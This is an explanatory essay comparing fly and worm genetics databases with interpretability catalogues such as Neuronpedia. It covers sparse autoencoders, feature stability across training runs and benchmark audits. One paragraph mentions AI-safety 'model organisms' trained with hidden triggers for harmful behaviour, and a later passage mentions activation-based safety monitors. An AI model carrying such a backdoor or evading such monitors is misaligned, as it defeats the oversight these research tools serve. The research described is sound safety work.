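# What model-organism databases teach about building shared infrastructure for interpretability research

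## What biologists share and what interpretability researchers release

A model organism is a species that many laboratories study because they can pool what they learn about it. The best-known examples are the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the mouse, baker's yeast and the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Over about a century, biologists studying these species have created newsletters, collections of living strains, public databases and controlled vocabularies so that one laboratory's findings reach the others in a usable form.

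Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who build a network specify how it learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to discover its inner workings, much as biologists do with a worm's. They now publish catalogues of tens of millions of internal components of language models, most with a short description written by another language model. They have few common rules for naming these components or checking the descriptions. Biologists have worked on a similar problem for much longer, and how much of their solution carries over depends on how alike the two cases are.

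### How biologists pool their results

Early geneticists needed, above all, a common set of names from one another. *Re-Thinking Organisms*, Leonelli and Ankeny's study of four organism databases, describes how Calvin Bridges took charge of labelling the mutant flies in T. H. Morgan's laboratory and spread his classification through an informal newsletter. Mouse geneticists used a newsletter to exchange news of mutant stocks and breeding experiments. Worm researchers had the *Worm Breeder's Gazette* and held annual meetings at which they promoted an ethos of sharing data.

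Researchers can learn from a newsletter that a mutant exists, but they get the animal itself from a stock centre, which keeps living strains and sends them to laboratories on request. A researcher who doubts a published result, or wants to extend it, can order the same strain instead of breeding a new one that may differ from the original in unknown ways.

The newsletters survived into the 1980s, but editors had to update them by hand and mail them out, and they could not keep up as the readership grew into the tens of thousands. By the early 2000s, more than 16,000 laboratories were working on *Arabidopsis* alone. Genome sequencing created a different problem, because journals publish claims and the evidence for them, and a raw DNA sequence supports no particular claim until somebody uses it. Leonelli and Ankeny argue that the publishing system had no good place for such data. Interpretability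 researchers have much the same problem, because one training run can yield many thousands of components, and nobody will write a paper about most of them.

Model-organism databases took over both jobs. Each one gathers what biologists know about a species and relies on curators, trained people who read papers and enter the findings in standard form. Leonelli and Ankeny found that a typical group has only five to ten curators, most of them biologists rather than software engineers. The databases also link data to the stock centres that hold the specimens behind it. *FlyBase 102* (St. Pierre, Ponting and colleagues, 2013) reported that the fly database held over 2.5 million report pages drawn from more than 42,000 research papers. FlyBase fell into a funding crisis in 2025. *WormBase* (Harris, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2019) reported that the worm database's audience had grown from about 300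 active laboratories to more than 1,400.

Database entries are of little use if laboratories use different words for the same body part. Databases therefore use ontologies, which are controlled vocabularies with a definition for each term and specified relations between terms. An annotation is an entry that attaches one of these terms to a gene and gives the source and evidence. In FlyBase's vocabulary, "wing vein" is below "wing", so a search for "wing" also returns mutants that curators tagged only with "wing vein". The vocabulary also includes synonyms and alternative spellings, so users can search without knowing the approved term.

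St. Pierre and colleagues give an example of a search that curation makes possible. They look for every gene with a mutant form that curators have tagged with the term "stem cell" and get 746 genes. They then find that 513 of these have at least one known human counterpart. Assembling that list from the journals would mean reading a large part of the fly literature.

The curators of the fly, mouse and yeast databases created the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for classifying what gene products do, so that users could compare findings across species. It had spread to hundreds of species by the time Leonelli and Ankeny wrote. They stress that it isn't neutral, because curators have to choose among the terms of rival fields. Researchers who want others to find their data also come to prefer the database's words to their own. A shared vocabulary therefore affects how biologists present their work,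 and probably how they think about it.

Most of the dates below come from Leonelli and Ankeny, and FlyBase's comes from St. Pierre and colleagues.

| Date | Institution |
|---|---|
| 1922 | Mouse geneticists start the Mouse Club newsletter |
| 1934 | Bridges's newsletter becomes known as the *Drosophila Information Service* |
| 1975 | The *Worm Breeder's Gazette* begins |
| Late 1970s | The worm community gains a strain centre, the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center |
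| Late 1980s | ACeDB ("A C. elegans Database") begins, for genetic data only |
| 1992 | FlyBase begins |
| Late 1990s | Database curators create the Gene Ontology |
| Around 2000 | WormBase succeeds ACeDB |
| 2001 | WormBase and the *Arabidopsis* database join the Gene Ontology |

These things last. WormBase finished moving off the old AceDB software only around 2019, some thirty years after its predecessor began.

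### Activations, features and labels

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is a single number. Many neurons are active on several unrelated subjects, so if researchers catalogue a network by noting which texts activate each neuron, the notes often make no sense as a description of one thing.

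Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common answer. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers hope stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to 1990s research on sparse coding, and note that by mid-2024 researchers could apply it to models with billions of parameters.

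Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, trained an SAE on layer 6 of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. At that layer, the model represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, *x*. The SAE has 16,384 features. One example is number 14891, which Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such features, labels "details about camera lenses and lens elements". Suppose the model has reached the last word of the sentence "This lens has eleven glass elements".

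The SAE first encodes *x* as 16,384 numbers, one strength for each feature:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ a list of learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and in a trained SAE almost every strength is zero on any given token. On the word "elements", the camera-lens feature might have a strength of 5, with a few dozen other features active for glass, for numbers or for the grammar of the sentence. (The strengths here and below are invented.) The SAE then decodes, that is, it tries to rebuild the original list from the active features alone:

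$$\hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, itself a list of 2,048 numbers. The rebuilt list $\hat{x}$ is therefore five times the camera-lens direction, plus the other active directions at their own strengths, plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over a great deal of text:

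$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for every unit of strength. If λ is 2, including the camera-lens feature at strength 5 adds 10 to the penalty. If that lowers the error from 40 to 20, the total loss falls by 10. If it lowered the error by only 4, the loss would rise by 6. Designers usually fix every direction at length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

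Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists new SAEs, including one for the model Qwen 3 8B with about 65,000 features, of which roughly 80 are active on an average token.

This arithmetic doesn't produce a description in words. The SAE outputs feature 14891 and its direction, and a person or a model has to work out what the number stands for. For the camera-lens feature, Neuronpedia searched 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, for text on which the feature is active, and the language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the label. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), by the makers of Neuronpedia, describes the usual procedure as asking an outside model what pattern a set of text snippets has in common. It acknowledges that the wording of the request and the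 choice of what to show the model rest on "vibes".

WormBase also publishes more than 160,000 machine-written summaries of genes in ten nematode species. But its software composes them from structured, curated entries in the database, which readers can check. A feature's label is backed only by text snippets and activation strengths. The label does resemble an annotation, but only slightly, because nobody has yet done the curator's work.

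### Circuits and attribution graphs

Researchers can learn little from a single feature about how a model arrives at an answer, so they look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts of a network that together carry out one behaviour. One of their main tools is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

If a model continues the prompt "To get a wider view, the photographer changed the" with "lens", an attribution graph for that prompt would have a node for each prompt token, each active feature, and the output "lens", with arrows weighted by strength of influence. A strong arrow from "photographer" to a camera-lens feature, and another from that feature to the output, would suggest that "photographer" influenced the output partly through that feature. The researcher can then test this by setting the feature to zero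 and rerunning the model to see whether "lens" becomes less likely.

The features in these graphs usually come from transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it approximates a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the input. Researchers can therefore trace influence through the layer, whereas an SAE only describes the activations at one point.

An attribution graph is a measurement on one sentence, so it isn't enough to establish a circuit, which is a claim about a behaviour. The camera-lens feature that matters in the photographer prompt may not matter when the model completes a sentence about telescopes or spectacles. To get from a graph to a circuit, researchers have to look at more prompts and decide which of the graph's many small arrows to leave out, and two researchers can decide differently.

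### From Microscope to Neuronpedia

The borrowing from biology began with pictures. In April 2020, as The Next Web (2020) reported, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with visualisations of every neuron in the significant layers of several well-known image-recognition networks, among them AlexNet and ResNet. OpenAI called these networks "model organisms" and drew the parallel explicitly: biologists concentrate on a few species, and Microscope would concentrate on a few models. (The announcement gives their number as eight in one place and nine in another.)

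Microscope's designers wanted every neuron to have its own link. In their example, a researcher suggests that unit 447 in one layer of the network InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector and a window detector in the previous layer. With links to all three, a sceptic can look at them within seconds, and nobody has to ask which of the five versions of InceptionV1 the researcher meant. Analytics India Magazine quoted a passage from the Microscope site that gave its primary value as "providing persistent, shared artefacts" for long-term comparative study, which could also describe the value of FlyBase.

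In AI safety, "model organism" now also means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to test whether their methods can find or remove the flaw. Such a model is closer to a laboratory animal with an induced disease than to a species. OpenAI's vision networks were model organisms in the older sense of something many researchers agree to study so that they can compare results. "Reference model" is a clearer name for a network used this way.

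Neuronpedia is now the main public catalogue for language models. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes its early history. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using data and code from OpenAI and the researcher Neel Nanda. In early 2024 he dropped a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and turned the site into a service for researchers, with an interface that let their programs query it. On 31 March 2025 he released the site's code and over four terabytes of its data to the public. The catalogue then covered 11 models and held more than 60 million features and similar items, more than 50 million explanations and over 3 billion recorded activations.

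Neuronpedia has grown quickly since. In June 2025 it added attribution graphs and a validator that checks graph files for errors and missing fields, a small piece of standard-setting that biologists would recognise. That autumn it added Llama 3.3 70B, its largest model until then, and rewrote many of the labels on Google's Gemma Scope features, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

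The biggest single addition came in January 2026, when Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced more than 64 million SAE and transcoder features across ten versions of Google's Gemma 3, with some pages and labels still to upload. Lin and Chanin followed in May with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations directly into English, sometimes incorrectly. In June they added pages for over 36,000 attention heads (the parts of a model that draw on earlier tokens) in 37 models. The Jacobian lens, which shows concepts a model represents internally while it answers, followed in July. Neuronpedia demonstrates it by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spiders" appears at the top of the lens's list, though the model never writes the word.

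On 9 November 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site added 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. It also added *ICA Lens*, a toolkit for finding meaningful directions with independent component analysis, an older statistical method that avoids the compute needed to train an SAE. Together with the 60 million entries of March 2025, the January and November additions total more than 130 million, not counting the smaller releases in between. By late November, Neuronpedia's home page listed 43 models and more than five terabytes of data.

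The growing variety of entries matters at least as much as their growing number. Fly and worm databases have added many new types of data, but they have attached most of it to genes. Neuronpedia began with neurons, moved to SAE features, then added transcoders, attention heads and several methods that use no dictionary, and has recently returned to neurons. Its users have not settled what the basic unit of a network is. A database can accommodate that by adding another type of page, but it is harder to see how a vocabulary or a rule for citing results could.

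### Comparable and cumulative results

To be useful in the way FlyBase is, a catalogue needs comparable and cumulative results more than it needs to be large. Results are comparable if two groups can tell whether they found the same thing, and cumulative if a later group can build on a finding without redoing it.

Comparison and cumulation can occur separately. Two laboratories might establish that they have found the same circuit but release so little material that a third has to start from nothing. A programmer can also download a feature's direction and use it to change a model's behaviour without knowing whether anyone else has found the same feature under another number. Stock centres mainly serve cumulation, and ontologies mainly serve comparison. The stem-cell search in FlyBase relied heavily on both, since the 746 genes had to carry the same tag in the same sense, and nobody had to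 repeat the experiments.

Current labels are hard to compare even within a single SAE. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, produced by different labelling methods using different language models. One label is just "ict". The other describes terms containing the root "ict", especially seizure vocabulary such as "ictal" and "epileptic". A reader who sees both labels together can guess how they are related, but one who found them in separate papers, without the feature's number, would have no reason to connect a fragment of spelling with epilepsy.

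Suppose a second group trains its own SAE on layer 6 of Gemma-2B and reports a feature for "photography equipment". A reader can't tell from the label whether this is the same camera-lens feature or a broader one that is also active on tripods and flashbulbs. Because both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, the group can at least compare the two directions, or check whether the features are active on the same tokens. If the second group had used a Llama model, the directions would be in different spaces, and the group could only compare the texts on which the features are active.

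Interpretability researchers have a better record of building on each other's work, because they usually release everything. Anyone can link to feature 14891, download its SAE and try it on new sentences. The exceptions tend to involve private models. Neuronpedia displays Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurements because they do not have the model's weights. A more basic limit is that the number 14891 refers to one entry in one dictionary from one training run, and a second run on the same activations may not produce a camera-lens feature at all.

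## Checking whether features are stable enough to catalogue

A catalogue is useful only if other people can rediscover what it lists. Fly geneticists could rely on this because a laboratory that repeated another's crosses would find the same gene in the same place, but researchers can't yet rely on it for the camera-lens feature or most others on Neuronpedia. Since early 2025, several groups have measured how often such features are found again.

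### How genes qualified

In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant, a student in Morgan's laboratory, published the first genetic map. He placed six inherited traits of the fly in a line along one chromosome by counting how often breeding separated them. He put two traits one unit apart if they separated in 1% of the offspring, and further apart if they separated more often. Anyone with the same flies could repeat the crosses and get the same order and roughly the same distances. In the 1930s geneticists examined the bands on the giant chromosomes in the fly's salivary glands and found that the genes lay along them in the same order as on the map. DNA sequencing later located the genes exactly. These methods have very little in common, so their agreement is good evidence that the genes were not products of any one technique.

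Geneticists could also test whether two mutations were in the same gene. The mutations *cinnabar* and *scarlet* both give a fly bright red eyes, so two laboratories that each found one might think they had found the same gene. But if they cross the two strains, the offspring have normal eyes, because each parent supplies a working copy of the gene that is faulty in the other. If both mutations were in the same gene, the offspring would have bright red eyes too. The test has exceptions, but it doesn't depend on how either laboratory described its flies.

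Database records of genes do change. Software predicts many genes from the DNA sequence, and better evidence may show that two predicted genes are one, or that one record covers two. A curator then merges or splits the records and keeps the old names as pointers to the new ones. This works because everybody shares the same underlying DNA sequence, and revising a record doesn't change it. The curator can therefore usually work out which old findings belong to which gene.

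A released model's weights are at least as fixed as a reference genome. Its features are less stable because they come from an SAE that researchers train afterwards, starting from random initial weights.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Researchers usually compare two features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An SAE lists its features in no meaningful order, so to compare two SAEs, researchers first have to decide which features correspond. Many use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

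Take two dictionaries of three directions each, in a space with only three dimensions. Dictionary A contains *a*₁ = (1, 0, 0), *a*₂ = (0, 1, 0) and *a*₃ = (0, 0, 1). Dictionary B contains *b*₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), *b*₂ = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and *b*₃ = (0, 0.96, −0.28). Their cosine similarities are:

| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*₂ | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| *a*₃ | 0 | 0.60 | −0.28 |

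There are six possible pairings. The best pairing matches *a*₁ with *b*₁, *a*₂ with *b*₃ and *a*₃ with *b*₂, for a total similarity of 0.80 + 0.96 + 0.60 = 2.36. The next best totals only 1.32. If "the same feature" means a similarity of at least 0.9, the dictionaries share one of their three features. At 0.7 they share two, and at 0.5 they share all three.

The pairing rule can also matter. The nearest neighbour of *b*₂ is *a*₂, but *a*₂ is already paired with *b*₃. If every feature in B could take its nearest neighbour, all three would pass at 0.7, two of them with the same partner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a nearest-neighbour share and a stricter one-to-one share, which is sensible because "percentage shared" could mean either.

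At a threshold of 0.7, *a*₃ has no counterpart in B, yet it equals 1.2 *b*₂ − *b*₃. Dictionary B spans the same plane as *a*₂ and *a*₃ but uses different directions, so a feature can fail to reappear even though B still contains the information it carried.

### How often features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By that rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features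 per SAE, the share was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the missing features looked good. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. The algorithm matched it with a feature in the second SAE that had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to stray characters inside longer words, so a catalogue built from the second SAE would lack the country-name feature.

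Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded the share of other runs in which each feature had a close match. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% had one in 5% or fewer. Features were more stable than in Paulo and Belrose's study, though the model, the dictionary size and the matching rule all differ.

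Removing the features that returned damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to rare fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their machine-written explanations, compared with 11% of those for stable features. But as a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, as *b*₂ and *b*₃ do in the small example. Gerasimov and colleagues think that much of the instability comes from SAEs representing a shared region with different axes, though they don't claim that this explains every case.

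Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but that share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The design of the SAE made more difference. In an SAE with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like the one in the formulas above, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable. However, it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. Designers who choose an SAE for its reconstruction may therefore get less stable features.

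Reconstruction is also a poor guide to whether training has gone on long enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features strictly matched those in the reference, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. They also prove that the features must converge as the data grows if certain conditions hold, including that training reaches the best possible dictionary and that only one such dictionary exists, up to reordering. The experiments with random starts suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

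A catalogue of features is still possible, but these findings suggest that each entry should include a reappearance rate, which takes several training runs to estimate. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from separate runs, removed duplicates and built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often. After brief extra training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. A modest number of runs was enough on GPT-2, but for the largest models even a few may require a lot of compute.

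### Features that split, combine and leave gaps

Features are harder to keep stable across dictionary sizes than across repeated runs with the same settings. Researchers have to choose how many features a dictionary will have, and different sizes give different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units can't be divided further. They tested for completeness and atomicity, mainly on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

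One test of completeness is to add features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. When an added feature duplicated one already there, the reconstruction generally got worse. When it had no close counterpart, the reconstruction tended to improve, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. In one comparison, an SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

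Larger dictionaries can also combine features that smaller ones list separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can list all six separately and use two features for a blue square. A larger one can list all nine combinations and use one feature, which the sparsity penalty favours. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The decomposition is far from exact, since the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions.

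The comparison with genes is weakest here. When a curator splits a gene record, the new version corrects an error. But a dictionary with separate features for "blue" and "square" and one with a single feature for "blue square" may both describe the model accurately, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task. A database could hold both dictionaries, but it would need to record how they are related.

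Some splits do little harm. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that one SAE had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and a user can easily combine the two. They also describe a more troublesome effect, absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover and a more specific feature activates instead.

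The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are two perpendicular directions of length one, and the model's activation on "short" contains both at strength 1. Using a separate feature for each adds 2λ to the penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them, at strength √2, reconstructs the same sum but adds only about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to fold part of the general direction into the feature for "short" and leave the general feature inactive on that word.

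Absorption happens in real SAEs. In one for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, but on "short" it is inactive and feature 1085 is active instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, the feature lost most of its influence on the model's spelling answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

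Looking only at the passages that activate a feature will not reveal such gaps. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new passages similar to those that had activated a feature, and counted how often the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that scored well on interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges thought most of the passages that failed to activate the feature were indistinguishable from the originals. The 82 features are only 6 per cent of the total, but the study had already excluded almost four-fifths of the features it sampled, mostly ones that were rare or did not respond to shortened excerpts. It also found that wider dictionaries, which cataloguers might prefer, had less reliable features on average.

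Duplication is the opposite problem. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and weighted each feature by its share of total activity. The features with the largest shares were harder to interpret and more likely to have near-copies elsewhere in the dictionary. Averaging over all features hides this pattern because thousands of minor features outnumber the high-share ones. The entries users encounter most often may therefore be among the least suitable for a catalogue.

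### Whether scores can pick out a good dictionary

A catalogue could avoid some of these problems by including only the best SAEs, if researchers could agree on which those are. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) offered a common set of tests in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, covering reconstruction, the detection of known concepts, interpretability and the separation of one concept from another.

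Designers had mostly compared SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but this only weakly predicted their other scores. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that the most general concepts end up in the smallest, did slightly worse on reconstruction than the best alternatives but scored highest on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine the measures into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

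David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, later audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which advises researchers to stop using two of its measures. Both involve switching off the features most closely tied to a concept and checking what a simple classifier can still detect. With 500 features switched off, scores on both measures fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin then trained four similar Matryoshka variants, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each random start.

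Even a dependable score might be weak evidence that the features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which they fixed some of the weights at random values, or let the feature directions turn at most 37 degrees from random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing particular facts (0.73 against 0.72). A turn of up to 37 degrees leaves room for some real learning, so the result is stronger evidence against the scores than against trained SAEs in general.

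Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so they could check how many of them SAEs found. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the directions while capturing about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth design found 43% of them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. They treated each SAE feature as a detector for the known feature it most resembled. The best SAE design reached an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.97. SAEs may well do worse on real models, because every concept in the artificial data is a straight direction by construction,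 the case that suits SAEs best.

A feature can also track a concept while having little effect on the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had Gemma 2 9B complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the feature that a statistical search ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but they found a similar mismatch across four pairs of models and SAEs. A catalogue entry that records only when a feature is active therefore omits its effect on the output, which many users will need to know.

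### Laboratories turn to other methods

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority, after simple linear classifiers did better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team kept working on SAEs, however, and later produced Gemma Scope 2, the source of Neuronpedia's largest single addition.

The natural language autoencoders and Jacobian lens that Neuronpedia added in 2026 don't supply a numbered list of features. They produce a description or a ranked list of words for a particular prompt. Researchers can store and compare these observations, but the methods don't provide a lasting unit, like a gene or feature 14891, to which researchers could attach later findings.

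Jack Lindsey announced in "Interpretability team priorities update" on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had previously put more emphasis on explaining networks completely, which has proved difficult. Lindsey reported better progress with tools that turn activations into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence.

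These decisions concern what is useful to two companies, so they don't settle whether stable features exist. But they make it riskier to design a database on the assumption that everyone will still be studying SAE features in five years.

### Standardising now or waiting

The main argument for waiting to set a standard is that researchers have not settled on which unit to catalogue. A committee writing a standard in 2024 would probably have built it around SAE features, and would now be trying to fit in attention heads, sentences and ranked words. Old standards are also hard to leave, as WormBase found with ACeDB. SAEBench shows how quickly a shared test can become the usual way of comparing designs, before anyone has checked all its measures. Biologists created the Gene Ontology more than eighty years after Sturtevant's map, when they already had a good idea of what they were classifying.

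But waiting can make some details hard to recover. Paulo and Belrose mention another group's finding that features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 match well. They learned from Google DeepMind, in private correspondence, that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed, which may partly explain the match. One extra field in the release notes would have made this public. Shared tests also make mistakes easier to find. Chanin could audit SAEBench because its designers had published their code and many groups had used the same measures.

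The arguments for waiting apply mainly to the definition of a feature and vocabularies built on it, while those for acting now apply mainly to materials and records, most of which would still be useful if methods changed. Bridges and his colleagues similarly began by exchanging stocks and news of mutants, long before they knew what a gene was made of.

Models are the most durable part of this infrastructure. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and Leask et al. and Gerasimov et al. still found it useful years later. Prompts also last if researchers keep the exact text and how the model splits it into tokens. Researchers can then run a new tool on the same sentences as an old one, and readers can see where the results differ.

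Recorded activations are also independent of any dictionary, but they take up a lot of space. At two bytes per number, the activations of one Gemma-2B layer over 500 million tokens would fill about two terabytes, compared with about five terabytes for all of Neuronpedia. It is usually cheaper to keep the model, text and code and recompute the activations. Ghosh and colleagues generated activations during training, used each one once, and did not keep them.

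Some tests depend more than others on the method being tested. The absorption test makes sense only for something like a sparse dictionary. Any method that can edit activations can be tested on whether it can change the country a model assigns to Paris without changing the language the model says people speak there. SynthSAEBench also works for more than one kind of method, since it was used to run the same test on SAEs and ordinary classifiers. Using it on a natural language autoencoder would also require someone to judge whether the autoencoder's sentence names the right concept, but the benchmark's artificial features have no names.

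A system built on these layers can still include records for features. Each record would need to list the model, layer, training text, dictionary size and random seed, and ideally the feature's reappearance rate. If researchers later stop using SAEs, they can retire those records and keep the prompts and test results.

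## Choosing common models and naming their parts

Researchers can build a shared collection of prompts and test results fastest if many of them study the same models and can say exactly which part they measured. Biologists concentrated on a few species, agreed on a standard strain of each, and named genes and mutations by strict rules. Interpretability researchers also share a handful of models, but they replace these models often and name the parts in several incompatible ways.

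### A few species and a standard strain

Most of the main species came into genetics through one person or laboratory with a particular question. According to Leonelli and Ankeny, Morgan's laboratory took up the fly to map its chromosomes, Clarence Cook Little took up the mouse to study diseases such as cancer, and Sydney Brenner took up the worm in 1960s Cambridge to study the nervous system. Plant scientists promoted *Arabidopsis* in the late 1970s as a "botanical Drosophila". Other biologists then studied quite different questions in these species, partly because so much was already known about them.

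Leonelli and Ankeny argue that a rich database strengthens this tendency. A biologist who starts work on the worm immediately has a genome, thousands of described mutants and good search tools, while one who picks an obscure beetle has to build them. They think this may be the strongest incentive to stay with the same few species, and they note that biologists who promote a new model organism regard database funding as a crucial step. Their argument fits the scale of use that Öztürk-Çolak, Marygold and colleagues (2024) report in *FlyBase*, with more than 800,000 page views a month and a list of over 1,900 fly laboratories. But the database's effect is hard to separate from that of everything else a big community has, such as stocks, training and colleagues who review grant proposals.

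These databases also help people who work on other species. *WormBase in 2022* (Davis, Zarowiecki and colleagues, 2022) reports that the database recently added ten more relatives of *C. elegans*. WormBase's curators give priority to species that help explain *C. elegans* or matter in medicine or farming.

Individual worms differ, so researchers also need a standard strain to compare mutants with, and they use N2, which comes from Bristol. Davis and colleagues explain that geneticists assembled the reference genome from the DNA of several N2 stocks, so no living stock matches it precisely. Worm researchers and the strain centre have since produced a second reference, with at least 53 additional genes, from VC2010, a widely available strain descended from N2. A neural network is a more exact standard, because every intact copy of its weights file is identical.

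### The reference models in use

Six models or families of models account for much of the published work on features.

| Model | Developer and year | What attracts researchers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | OpenAI, 2019 | Cheap to run, many earlier results, SAEs for all 12 layers |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, 2023 | Public training text, and saved copies from throughout training |
| Gemma 2 | Google, 2024 | The Gemma Scope collection of SAEs |
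| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta, 2024 | 256 SAEs and transcoders covering every layer |
| Gemma 3 | Google, 2025 | The Gemma Scope 2 collection, in five model sizes |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, 2025 | Can write out its reasoning before it answers |

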